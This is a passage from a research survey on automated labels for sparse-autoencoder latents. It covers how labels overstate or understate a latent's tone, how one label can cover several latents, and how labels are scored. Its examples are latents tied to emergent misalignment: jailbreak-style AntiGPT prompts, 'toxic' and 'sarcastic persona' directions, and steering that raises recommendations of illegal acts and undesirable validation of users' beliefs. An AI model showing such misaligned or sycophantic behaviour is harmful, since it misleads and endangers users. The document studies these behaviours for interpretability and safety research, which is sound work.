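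Arditi and Chen found AntiGPT prompts among the texts that most activate the latent, but they also found that it is active more generally on opposites and antonyms, and they called it an "opposite" feature. Their interpretation also explains the jailbreaks, since AntiGPT prompts are largely requests for opposites. The first half of Claude's label is therefore correct, but its emphasis is misleading, because a reader who remembered only the part about safety guidelines would not expect the latent to be active on a vocabulary exercise about "hot" and "cold".

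Each step so far could have pushed the label toward evaluative wording. The latent was a candidate because its direction matched the change caused by training on bad medical advice. Half of the 16 passages that Claude received came from chat logs, and all 16 were among the strongest examples. Claude also had to judge the latent's relevance to misalignment. Because all of these conditions were present, we can't tell from this case which of them mattered. It's also possible that AntiGPT prompts activate this latent more than anything else does, in which case Claude described its examples accurately and the problem is the sample.

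An easy partial test would be to have an explainer write a new label using only the passages on the latent's Neuronpedia page. Those passages all come from the pre-training data, so they differ from the sample that Claude labelled. If jailbreaks were absent from the new label, the chat logs would be the likely reason for their prominence in the original.

Four of the ten Llama labels, including this one, start with something general and then use the word "particularly" to introduce jailbreaks or other harmful material. The label for latent 117666 starts with "step-by-step procedural instructions", which would include cooking recipes. The emphasis then shifts to harmful procedures and sexual violence presented as the monologues of fictional villains. Arditi and Chen did not discuss this latent individually, so it isn't clear whether the general half of the label again describes the latent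 better.

The label for latent 33274 adds emphasis on misconduct more than on tone, since even a polite AntiGPT prompt is an attempt to get round a chatbot's rules. The case is therefore good evidence that a label can overstate a latent's connection with bad behaviour, but weaker evidence that it can overstate a connection with hostile or unpleasant language.

### The explainer's own habits

Explainers are usually chatbots trained to detect and avoid harmful content. This training may lead them to use stock phrases about harm too readily.

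The closest evidence comes from content moderation. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied comments that people had judged harmless but language models had flagged as toxic. They asked GPT models to explain these mistakes. The explanation for "Can you read?" was that the speaker probably meant to belittle or mock someone's understanding. The researchers found such explanations generic and "over-aligned with safety norms", with few details about the people or the situation. They switched to another method because they considered the explanations too uninformative.

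This result is limited evidence about SAE labels. The prompt told the model to explain why the comment was toxic and to describe the likely persona behind it, so the model had no opportunity to disagree. The researchers also based the finding on their reading of the answers, without a count. It shows what a model may write after being told that a text is bad. An explainer told that its user is looking for misalignment is in a somewhat similar position, but one given a neutral prompt is not.

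The same researchers did count the mistaken verdicts. About half of GPT-4o's false alarms concerned comments without any offensive terms, so rude words alone can't explain them. In a further test, the models imagined who might have made each comment and in what situation. Politics, debate and conspiracy theories were more prominent in the situations they imagined for false alarms than for comments they had correctly passed. Adding topic cues in front of comments also changed how often the models flagged them. If explainers make the same associations, they may give political latents harsher labels than the texts deserve. However, this test used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 8B, which are several generations old, and the researchers found that larger models generally raised fewer false alarms.

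Automated labels can also err in the opposite direction, describing a latent neutrally when it responds to a hostile word. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that is active on the word "Hates" in film titles. An earlier automated label called it a latent for third-person singular verbs, but texts written to match that label failed to activate the latent, so the label was wrong. One example can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that explainers don't always favor the language of harm.

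Arditi and Chen's list also contains some restrained labels. Two of them include harmless uses that a more alarmist label would have left out. Claude's label for a Qwen latent about hopelessness and despair includes academic discussions of learned helplessness, a psychological theory. Its label for a latent about code injection attacks includes discussions of web security alongside malicious code.

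Different explainers write different labels. *FADE* reports that stronger models write better ones. Van der Ben and colleagues compared Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini and found that changing the explainer altered the wording about as much as changing the corpus did. None of this work ranks explainers by how harsh or kind their labels are.

### Reading the promoted tokens

The logit lens doesn't require choosing texts, but someone still has to interpret a short list of words. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used it to describe the latents their attribution method had selected. They considered many of the promoted tokens related to misalignment and gave nine examples from the first 15 latents: "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent", "hypocrisy", "alarm", "pathetic", "hacker", "satan" and "immoral".

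Some of these words name misconduct, but people often use "hypocrisy", "pathetic" and "immoral" to condemn someone else. A model that promotes "hypocrisy" may be about to accuse a politician of it. A token list has no context to show who is criticising whom, so it is easy to mistake words of blame for signs of bad behaviour. The nine words are selected examples, so they can't show how many of the other latents promoted mild or meaningless tokens.

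One latent in that study has three published interpretations. Dupre la Tour and Mossing were searching for latents linked to two kinds of behaviour in separate models. One model had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, a behaviour they call undesirable validation. To their surprise, the same latent ranked first in both searches. Steering well-behaved models with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest effects of any latent they tested for either behaviour.

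They then examined the latent in three ways:

| Evidence | Who interpreted it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Web passages that most activate the latent | GPT-5 | long political argument about policy, governance and ideology, including "emotionally charged public commentary" |
| Tokens that its direction promotes | Dupre la Tour and Mossing | dramatic or extreme, with negative valence |
| Answers from models steered with it | GPT-5 | "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary", often with violent or extreme rhetoric |

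GPT-5's interpretation of the web passages mostly describes their subject matter. It isn't entirely neutral, since "emotionally charged" describes a manner of writing, but it contains neither praise nor condemnation. This is slight evidence against the worry that explainers automatically treat politics as toxic. GPT-5 also interpreted the steered answers, so the much harsher language there can't be due to a difference between explainers, but the material it was interpreting was different.

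The token list is more mixed than its summary suggests, and "extreme" describes the whole list better than "negative" does. "Outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil" are clearly negative. But "EVERYTHING", "utterly", "Whoever" and "unequiv" (presumably the start of "unequivocal") are emphatic or sweeping, and "embrace" is positive if anything.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing named the latent "provocative", a word from GPT-5's description of the steered answers. The name is reasonable for the latent's effect. Someone who saw only the web passages might have called it "political commentary" without suspecting that the latent could make a model misbehave. But "provocative" could mislead as a description of the text where the latent is active, because a long, passionate article about school funding need not be provocative.

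Even as a name for the effect, the label fits hostility better than excessive agreement. A model that endorses a user's mistaken beliefs is too agreeable, which is hard to describe as aggressive. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also use the phrase "over-the-top", which fits both behaviours better because a model can be excessively hostile or excessively agreeable. If the latent mainly represents excess, the negative part of its name comes from the situations in which they tested it.

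Promoted tokens can also be milder than the texts. The description of Wang and colleagues' sarcastic advice latent mentions "reckless schemes", but the latent promotes neutral tokens such as "align" and "compose", so the judgment comes from the texts. Researchers had picked out both example latents for their effect on misbehaviour. Comparing the three kinds of evidence across a few hundred ordinary latents would show whether either pattern is typical.

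### Shortening the label

A short name has little room for qualifications. Claude's label for the code injection latent covers both attacks and discussions of how to prevent them. Shortened to two words, it could become "malicious code" or "web security". Both names are defensible, but only "malicious code" sounds like a warning.

Language models can also shorten descriptions. In *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025), a study of the side effects of fine-tuning, a model reduces each description to one or two words, so a description about divine or supernatural beings becomes "religion". The study presents these summaries as unbiased because the model isn't restricted to a fixed list of categories. That removes one source of bias, but the model still selects which part of a longer description to keep. "Religion" is an easy case because it names a subject without judging it.

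Van der Ben and colleagues used one version of their prompt to request labels of a sentence or two and another to request labels of at most ten words. They did this to study scores, but it would also be a convenient way to test whether shorter labels are harsher.

When people shorten a label, the explainer's wording may also influence what they notice. Kim and colleagues observed this while three interpretability researchers were checking labels in DECODE, their system for diagnosing faulty ones. One researcher read the phrases on which several explainers agreed before looking at the passages. For a latent with the phrase "missing", this researcher searched for that idea, found few matches and marked the labels as inadequate, but later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two other latents. The two researchers who looked at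 the passages first did not have this problem.

Three people are too few to establish how common the effect is, but it could affect misalignment research. Arditi and Chen had Claude's labels and misalignment ratings available when they reviewed their 200 latents. A person who has just read "bypass AI safety guidelines" may look for jailbreaks and pay less attention to antonyms. Arditi and Chen avoided that mistake with latent 33274, which shows that a careful reader can reject the explainer's label.

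### Labels that leave tone out

Explainers can also fail to mention a tone that the texts have. Kim and colleagues use the category Missed Context for labels that omit a shared context "such as topic, domain, or tone". In their case study, the three experts used DECODE to sort all 16,384 latents of an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-9B. Each expert assigned final categories to about a hundred latents by hand, and a classifier trained on those decisions sorted the rest.

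The table shows the totals, with the number sorted by hand in brackets.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Missed Context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Missed Syntax (overlooked word forms or spelling) | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Noisy Activation (no coherent pattern) | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
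| Incoherent Splitting (an arbitrary division between two latents) | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |

Missed Context accounts for between 1.5% and 4.5% of the latents. These totals are based on only two or three hand-sorted examples per expert, so they are weak evidence that explainers seldom overlook tone. Kim and colleagues checked the results against a reference set of 233 latents, which one of them had sorted with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, with all five categories counting equally. The experts' decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29. Kim and colleagues consider the finer distinctions between types of failure unreliable.

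The reference set contains 11 cases of Missed Context, or just under 5%. The set isn't a random sample, because the system deliberately gave the experts many ambiguous latents. Missed Context covers topic, domain and tone, so there is no way to tell how many of the 11 labels missed a tone.

The case study is still useful because it treats missing tone as an ordinary labeling failure, like a missing topic or spelling pattern. A full account of evaluative bias would have to include labels that are too bland as well as those that are too harsh.

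None of the five categories covers labels that add a judgment. If an explainer described a set of calm articles about burglary as "content promoting crime", an expert should reject the label, but would then have to decide which pattern the label had missed or whether the latent was just noisy. The small number of Missed Context cases therefore does not indicate how often explainers add words of praise or blame.

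### How to measure the tone of labels

A direct measurement would compare the valence of a label with the valence of the texts that activate the latent. People could rate both on a scale from −1 for very negative to +1 for very positive, without knowing which label belongs to which texts. For each latent, researchers would sample the same number of passages from each of ten activation bands containing equal numbers of examples, and calculate

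T = average valence of the passages from all ten bands

L = valence of the label

bias = L − T

A negative result would mean that the label sounds worse than the latent's texts, and a positive result would mean that it sounds better.

Here is an invented example based on latent 33274. Suppose the passages in the strongest band are mostly jailbreaks, with an average valence of −0.6, while those in the other nine bands are about antonyms and average 0. T is then −0.06. An explainer that receives only the strongest passages writes a label with a valence of −0.5, so the bias is −0.44. The label is slightly milder than those passages, so in this case its harshness would come entirely from the choice of passages.

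An unpleasant subject can lower a label's valence rating even when the wording is neutral. "Descriptions of torture" and "depraved cruelty" would both get low ratings, but only the second contains a judgment. Raters should score the subject and the judgmental wording separately, and record harmful intent as a third item. It may also be hard to use the same scale for a ten-word label and a long passage, so comparisons between two labels for the same latent would be more trustworthy than the size of any single gap between a label's rating and a passage's.

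The most useful comparison would have an explainer label the same passages under two prompts, one with neutral instructions like those of van der Ben and colleagues and one that mentions a search for misalignment. Since the passages stay the same, a consistent difference in valence would have to come from the instructions. Each prompt would need several runs, because an explainer's wording varies between runs.

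Work on filters for harmful prompts provides a precedent for this. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), GPT-4o mini explained the same user prompt twice, once on the assumption that it was safe and once on the assumption that it was unsafe. For prompts already known to be unsafe, the researchers kept only the suspicious words that appeared in both answers. This was meant to remove words that the model had given only because of the assumption in the question. A similar rule for latents would keep "jailbreak" in a label only if it also appeared under the neutral prompt.

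Researchers could test the other entry points at the same time. Two corpora, two ways of choosing passages and two prompts make eight combinations, so 500 latents would need 4,000 labels for each explainer and run. The labels would be cheap to generate, so most of the expense would be the human ratings. A language model could do some of the rating, but it might share the explainer's tendencies, so people would have to check a large share of its ratings.

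The sample should include random latents as well as those linked to misalignment. If a safety-focused prompt makes labels harsher only for latents whose texts are already harmful, the harsher labels may just be more accurate. If it also makes labels harsher for latents about cooking or train timetables, it is adding a judgment that the texts don't support. The sample should also include latents for flattery, gratitude and joy, because excessive praise would otherwise go unnoticed. Arditi and Chen have released their Llama and Qwen SAEs, so latent 33274 is available for such a test.

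## How one evaluative label can cover several different latents

A label can match its latent's texts in content and tone and still fit many other latents equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) calls this descriptive collision. It matters for misalignment research because readers who see a shared name such as "misaligned persona" may think researchers have found the same thing several times, when the findings may be different.

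### Measuring collision

All the latents with the same label form what McCann calls a collision cluster. The resolution of a set of labels measures how well they identify latents. If one of N latents is picked at random and someone is told only its label, resolution is the average information they gain about which latent it was, measured in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates.

I(F; A) = log₂ N − Σ (n_a / N) log₂ n_a

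F is the latent, A is its label, and n_a is the number of latents with label a. The sum runs over the distinct labels. Log₂ N is the number of bits needed to single out one of the N latents, and the sum is the average number still needed once the label is known. Eight latents with eight different labels have a resolution of 3 bits. If two labels cover four latents each, the resolution falls to 1 bit.

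McCann applied the formula to 722 latents from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M, which experts had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The experts used 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents. On average, a label provided 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a latent among the 722, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely latents.

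McCann reports a mean cluster size of 3.07 latents per label. More than half of the labels apply to a single latent, while a few apply to dozens. A latent picked at random therefore belongs, on average, to a much larger cluster of at least 20 latents, a minimum calculated from the fifteen largest clusters alone.

Some of this overlap may be harmless, because a model may carry the same information from one layer to the next. McCann accepts that repeated labels can then reveal something real about the model. The "plural nouns" latents come from 18 different places in the two models, and 60 of the 106 labels used more than once span at least two layers. But information carried between layers doesn't explain the label "she", which covers ten latents from a single place.

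The experts also noticed differences that their short labels left out. In optional notes, they recorded that one "plural nouns" latent was active in algebra, another in several languages, and others when the next word was likely to be "are" or "were". They wrote notes for 70 latents, and for 39 of these they used hedging words such as "mostly" or "except".

None of this is direct evidence about moral labels, because people wrote these labels and the fifteen most common all concern nouns, verbs, grammatical subjects or pronouns. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more often but did not measure this. The formula counts only exact matches, and the expert labels averaged three words. Sentence-length labels like the ones Claude wrote for Arditi and Chen would rarely match word for word, so the risk comes mainly when someone shortens them or sorts them into groups.

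*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) fine-tuned four models on bad data and found the latents whose activation rose or fell most. It then classified the top 200 in each direction by hand, using the latents' written explanations. In all four models, the latents that rose included groups for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay. This agreement is between labels, and some of it could come from the explainers' tendency to use certain words. Two latents in the "manipulation" group may have little in common besides that label.

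### The names of the ten OpenAI latents

Wang and colleagues named each of their ten latents but also used two broader terms. "Sarcastic persona" covers #89, #31 and #55. They introduced "misaligned persona" right after describing these three and the toxic persona latent, #10, so the term could mean those four or all ten. The table applies McCann's formula to each choice.

| Names | Calculation | Resolution |
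|---|---|---|
| Ten different names | log₂ 10 | 3.32 bits |
| "Sarcastic persona" for #89, #31 and #55 | 3.32 − (3/10) log₂ 3 | 2.85 bits |
| "Misaligned persona" for those three and #10 | 3.32 − (4/10) log₂ 4 | 2.52 bits |
| One name for all ten | 3.32 − log₂ 10 | 0 bits |

These figures apply only if the reader already knows that the latent is one of the ten. Singling out one of the SAE's 2.1 million latents would take about 21 bits. Wang and colleagues named so few of these latents that we can't know how many others would also fit the name "toxic persona".

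Giving ten latents the same label loses no important information if they all represent the same thing.

### Directions and behaviour

Wang and colleagues checked whether the latents represent the same concept by calculating the cosine similarity between each pair of directions. The latents were significantly more similar to each other than random latents are, but not equivalent. The most similar were the three "sarcastic persona" latents and #340, "what not to do". The "sarcastic persona" group excludes #340, so even this fairly careful grouping doesn't quite match the similarities.

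Some similarity is expected because Wang and colleagues chose the latents for their effect on misbehaviour. Directions with similar effects are likely to overlap, regardless of which texts activate them.

Two latents can also look similar simply because both point partly along a direction that dominates the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in the middle layers of ten open models, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations. If two latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with that direction, the overlap adds 0.25 to their similarity with each other. This is probably a minor concern here, because only about 1% of the latents in those models pointed partly along the dominant direction and helped to reconstruct it, and Wang and colleagues used random latents for comparison. But their SAE also came from a middle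 layer, so it would be worth removing any dominant direction and repeating the calculation.

The latents' effects on behaviour are better evidence that they differ. Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with them on a broader set of 179 prompts that tested for several kinds of misbehaviour. Latent #10 increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors. Latent #31, "sarcasm/satire", could produce factual errors. Latent #55, "sarcasm in fiction", most readily produced satirical or absurd answers.

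These differences are hard to explain if the latents are weaker and stronger versions of one quality. In that case, latent #10, which has by far the largest effect on the main misalignment score, should have raised factual errors at least as much as #31 did.

The distinctions also help explain how the fine-tuned models behave. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate #31 and #55, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate #249, "understatement". Models trained on obviously wrong advice also tended to give absurd answers, which fits the activity of #55. A safety team told only that "misaligned persona latents" had become more active could not have predicted those answers.

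The match is far from complete, since no fine-tuned model had the same pattern of misbehaviour as any single latent. The comparison between #55 and absurd answers also used only one training run per dataset. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the latents relate to behaviour.

### The case for a common name

Latents that differ may still share a component worth naming. All ten latents can make a model more or less misaligned. Wang and colleagues point to work by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who found a single direction that made a well-behaved model misaligned. Removing that direction from many misaligned models made them behave better. If each of the ten latents points partly along such a direction, "misaligned persona" could be a fair name for what they share.

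That direction may not be present in every kind of misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes a search for misalignment directions in models trained on several datasets, using a method based on that of Soligo and colleagues. The directions were nearly orthogonal, and the paper concludes that there is "no single 'evilness' vector". It studies a different route to misalignment, so the two findings are compatible. Together they suggest that models trained on bad advice or insecure code may share a component that other misaligned models lack. Measuring the cosine similarity between each of the ten latents and a general misalignment direction would show how much of that direction each latent contains.

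Several latents could also reasonably share a label if the SAE had split one concept among them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* uses the term "feature sharding" for latents that have similar directions but are active in different contexts. For example, an SAE might represent colour with one latent in passages with gendered language and with others in other settings.

The same paper includes a real pair from Pythia-160M. One latent is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In the sample, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction where neither latent was active made the model more likely to continue with the token "aim", and the overall effects of the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.94. Someone who saw only the texts that activate these latents would label them as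 two different grammatical patterns, although they have almost the same effect on the model's output.

The three "sarcastic persona" latents look a little like shards, since they cover sarcasm in advice, in reported speech and in fiction. But true shards should have nearly the same effects, and #31 and #55 seem to produce different kinds of bad answer. "Sarcastic persona" is therefore a reasonable family name, as long as nobody assumes the three are interchangeable. The case for including #10 is weaker, because its direction is less similar to theirs and its top texts are mostly about something else.

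It isn't clear how often SAEs split concepts without a good reason. An expert in Kim and colleagues' case study found a latent that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own latent. Both labels were accurate, and the expert noticed the odd division only by comparing the two latents. The experts counted very few such splits, but their totals are probably too low, since each expert found only 23% to 44% of the splits in the reference set. Wang and colleagues' SAE also has about 128 times as many latents, which leaves more room for splitting.

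A shared label doesn't show whether two latents represent parts of one concept. Suppose two latents are both labelled "hostile remarks". The SAE might have split one concept into a latent for sports forums and another for office emails. Or one latent might activate on insults and the other on articles that quote insults to condemn them. An explainer could easily give both latents the same label in either case, but the error would matter much more in the second case to someone looking for a hostile persona.

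The similarity of two latents' labels only roughly predicts the similarity of their directions. Across 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports a rank correlation of 0.42 between label similarity and direction similarity, where 1 would mean that they always rose together.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends looking for duplicate latents by comparing their directions, and suggests that checking whether they are active at the same time may also help. The second check works for true duplicates, which tend to be active together, but would miss shards like the pair from Pythia. Finding shards also requires comparing the latents' effects on the model's output.

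### Discrimination scoring

A label that fits a whole family of latents can still score well, because the usual score reflects only how well the label predicts where its own latent is active. McCann therefore proposes discrimination scoring, which tests whether a label separates its latent from the most similar ones:

- Choose k rival latents that are active on many of the same texts. McCann measures the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of texts that activate both latents divided by the number that activate at least one.

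- For each rival, collect m pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates only the original latent, and the other activates only the rival.

- Show the scorer the original latent's label and ask how likely each text is to activate that latent.

- Calculate the share of pairs in which the correct text gets the higher probability, then average over the rivals. A perfect label scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

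The example below compares latent #89, "sarcastic advice", with a single rival, #31, "sarcasm/satire". The texts are based on passages and chats that Wang and colleagues reproduce. The probabilities are invented, and the example assumes each text activates only one of the two latents. Each cell in the last two columns gives the probability for the #89 text, then for the #31 text.

| Text that activates #89 | Text that activates #31 | Label "sarcastic persona" | Label "sarcastic advice" |
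|---|---|---|---|
| Parody yoga class urging readers to push through unbearable pain | Politician's sarcastic dig at the Conservatives | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| Mock guide to creating a hostile workplace | Football coach's sarcastic answers to reporters | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.10 |
| Tips on solving global warming by ignoring it | Account of a song mocking what people do for beauty | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.20 |
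| Chatbot's description of a bad password | Satirical news article in the style of *The Onion* | 0.40, 0.85 | 0.80, 0.15 |

The scorer gets two of the four pairs right with the label "sarcastic persona", for a score of 0.5, and all four right with "sarcastic advice", for a score of 1. The broad label is true of latent #89 but doesn't help distinguish the two latents.

McCann's formula counts a tie as a miss, so a scorer that always gave both texts the same probability would score 0 rather than 0.5. Counting each tie as half a success would fix this.

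A good discrimination score doesn't show that every word in the label is right. "Cruel sarcastic advice" would probably also score 1 in this example, because "advice" is enough to separate the texts. To test "cruel", researchers would need a rival latent that is active on harmless sarcastic advice. For "toxic persona", useful rivals would include a latent for offensive quotations and one for passages that condemn offensive remarks. If the label could not separate latent #10 from those, "toxic" would describe the subject of the texts more than a type of speaker.

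McCann's way of choosing rivals would sometimes miss the right ones. The pair from Pythia has a Jaccard similarity of only 0.019, so neither latent would be likely to appear on the other's list of rivals. Choosing rivals with similar directions would find such pairs. McCann expects labels to rank in much the same order however the rivals are chosen, but has not tested this.

The method also needs 32 pairs for every latent, four for each of eight rivals, and McCann estimates that this takes roughly 32 times the resources of an ordinary score. That is a serious obstacle for an SAE with millions of latents, but not for a short list of latents linked to misalignment. Testing each of the ten OpenAI latents against the other nine would take 360 pairs.

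McCann did not run the test on any latents, but other researchers have run similar tests. In *SAEExplainer*, people used a label to decide which of two similar texts activated a latent. With the best method's labels, they averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50. The inactive texts did not come from a chosen rival latent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test that uses no label. A language model is given four texts that activate a latent and one that activates only other latents, and has to pick the odd one out. This shows whether a latent's texts have something recognisable in common, but not whether a label describes it.

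McCann also suggests a less compute-intensive correction, which divides a label's ordinary score by the number of latents that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would then fall to about 0.009.

Dividing a label's score by the number of latents that share it penalizes labels that are true of more than one latent. If an SAE has split sarcasm into three latents, "sarcasm" may be the best label for each of them, but its score would still fall by two thirds. The penalty also depends on how many latents researchers happen to have labelled. A mediocre label that scores 0.5 and is used for only one latent would rank above an excellent label that scores 0.9 but is used for two, because the excellent label's score would fall to 0.45.

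An explainer can avoid the penalty by changing one word. If it labeled the three latents "cynical sarcasm", "mocking sarcasm" and "toxic sarcasm", it would keep its full score for each, even if it had chosen the adjectives at random. A correction meant to make labels more precise could then reward added judgments that the texts don't support.

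## How labels are scored, and why an evaluative label can score well

Discrimination scoring, which tests a label against similar latents, is still mostly a proposal. Researchers usually use simulation, detection and fuzzing scores instead. A label with an unjustified word such as "hostile" can score well on any of these if the test texts provide no way to check that word.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

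Simulation is the original score, from Bills and colleagues' work on GPT-2 neurons. The scorer reads a label and a passage and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predicted activations p, over all tokens in all the passages:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are the averages of a and p. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the predictions are uncorrelated with the activations. Predicting every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually test only a few of the passages that activate the latent most and a few random ones.

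Detection is simpler because the scorer only has to predict whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent for the "tight end" position in American football. Given that label, the scorer should accept a sentence about the Patriots' tight end and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked words fit the label. Marking "tight end" would be correct, but marking "about" in a sentence about football coaches would be wrong, even though the sentence is on the right topic.

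Detection and fuzzing both produce yes-or-no answers, which researchers often summarise as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (true-positive rate + true-negative rate)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate. The true-positive rate is the share of positives (items the scorer should accept) that it accepts, and the true-negative rate is the share of negatives that it rejects. Averaging the two matters when the groups differ in size. EleutherAI tested detection with 50 active passages and 20 inactive ones per latent. A scorer that accepted every passage would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

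The three scores agree only in part. Paulo and colleagues report a rank correlation with simulation of 0.70 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

### An invented latent for opposites

Suppose a latent activates on opposites of every kind. In a hypothetical sample of 100 texts that activate it, 60 are hostile, such as prompts telling a chatbot to become its own evil twin, and 40 are harmless, such as vocabulary exercises. An explainer labels the latent "hostile opposite persona".

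Using this label, the scorer accepts the 60 hostile texts, rejects the 40 harmless ones and accepts no random text. It also wrongly accepts 70% of hostile texts that contain no opposites. The label's balanced accuracy then depends on which texts are in the test:

| Active texts in the test | Inactive texts in the test | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | Random | ½ (0.60 + 1.00) | 0.80 |
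| Only the strongest, all hostile | Random | ½ (1.00 + 1.00) | 1.00 |
| All 100 | Hostile, without opposites | ½ (0.60 + 0.30) | 0.45 |
| Only the strongest, all hostile | Hostile, without opposites | ½ (1.00 + 0.30) | 0.65 |

The label is the same in every row, yet its score ranges from perfect to worse than guessing. A scorer that applied the correct label, "opposites", without mistakes would get 1.00 every time, so the two labels would get the same score on the second test.

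Only the harmless active texts lower the label's score for leaving out harmless opposites. Only the hostile inactive texts, a kind of hard negative, show whether hostility alone is enough to get a yes from the scorer. Random texts rarely test this. If one in 100 is hostile, a set of 20 will contain no hostile text about 82% of the time.

A lenient scorer makes the problem harder to see. If it accepted half of the harmless opposites despite the word "hostile", the score in the first row would rise from 0.80 to 0.90.

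### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Labels written from only the passages that activate a latent most strongly tend to miss part of its range. Paulo and colleagues found this by testing labels on 100 active passages per latent, ten from each tenth of its activation range. They point out that a test limited to the strongest passages would have hidden the problem.

Another problem is that random inactive texts may not show that a label is too broad. EleutherAI describes a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it can still get a high simulation score, and random inactive texts will seldom contain the word in another context.

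Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, measured how well 18 scoring methods detect such errors. They started with good labels for neurons in vision and language models and a list of the inputs each label fitted. They imitated overly broad labels by adding random wrong inputs until the list was twice as long, and overly narrow labels by removing half of the correct inputs. A sound score should fall in both cases, and the table shows how often scores fell noticeably.

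| Score | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% |

A label that is too broad can score well mainly because most neurons and latents are rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on 100 texts out of 100,000, and a label fits those 100 plus 100 others. The label is wrong about half the texts it fits, but those 100 errors are only 0.1% of the inactive texts, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. Oikarinen and colleagues did not run their tests on SAE latents, but they note that SAE training encourages latents to activate very rarely, which should make the problem worse.

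The label "hostile opposite persona" is too narrow because it leaves out harmless opposites. It is also too broad in practice, because the scorer accepts hostile texts without opposites. The usual scores can show that the label is too narrow if the active texts cover the latent's whole range, but they are poorly suited to showing that it is too broad.

### Bad labels and bad latents

A low score can mean that the label is wrong, or that the latent is active on such a jumble of texts that no short label would fit. *FADE* separates these cases by measuring several things:

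- For clarity, a language model writes new texts based on the label. Clarity is high if these texts activate the latent more than random texts do.

- For responsiveness, a language model judges which existing texts contain what the label describes. Responsiveness is high if those texts activate the latent more than the others do.

- Purity uses the same judgments. It is high if the latent's strong activations occur only on texts that fit the label.

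A fourth measure, faithfulness, uses steering to test the latent's effect on the model's output.

*FADE* describes a latent that activates on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled simply "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high, but clarity is low because a text about belts in general need not contain the expression. The latent is fine, but its label needs to be more specific. Another latent activates strongly on "each" but also on many unrelated words, which lowers its purity, and rewording its label would not help much.

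*FADE* also compares two sets of labels for an SAE with about 16,000 latents. Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.43 for clarity and 0.60 for purity. New labels, written with a revised prompt, averaged 0.57 and 0.69. Both sets described the same SAE, so the low scores were at least partly due to the old labels.

High simulation scores did not rule out these faults. Among labelled neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top tenth by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and worse purity.

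Even so, *FADE*'s measures could miss the mistake in the invented example. If all 60 hostile texts activate the latent more strongly than the 40 harmless ones, every text that fits "hostile opposite persona" ranks at the top, so responsiveness and purity would both be perfect. Clarity would probably be high too, since new texts about hostile opposite personas would contain opposites. If hostility made no difference to the strength of activation, purity would drop to roughly 0.6 and reveal the error. The hardest judgment for these measures to detect is therefore one that fits only the strongest activations, which is also the kind an explainer shown only those activations is likely to add.

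### High scores from untrained models

A label can predict a latent's activity well even when the model has learned nothing about the concept the label names. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One random version kept the trained vectors for individual tokens, and the others were fully random.

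Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 latents from each SAE. The fuzzing and detection scores were often similar for trained and random models, particularly the larger ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced every token's input vector with fresh noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Labels for this control scored close to chance, which shows that the method gives low scores when there is no pattern to find.

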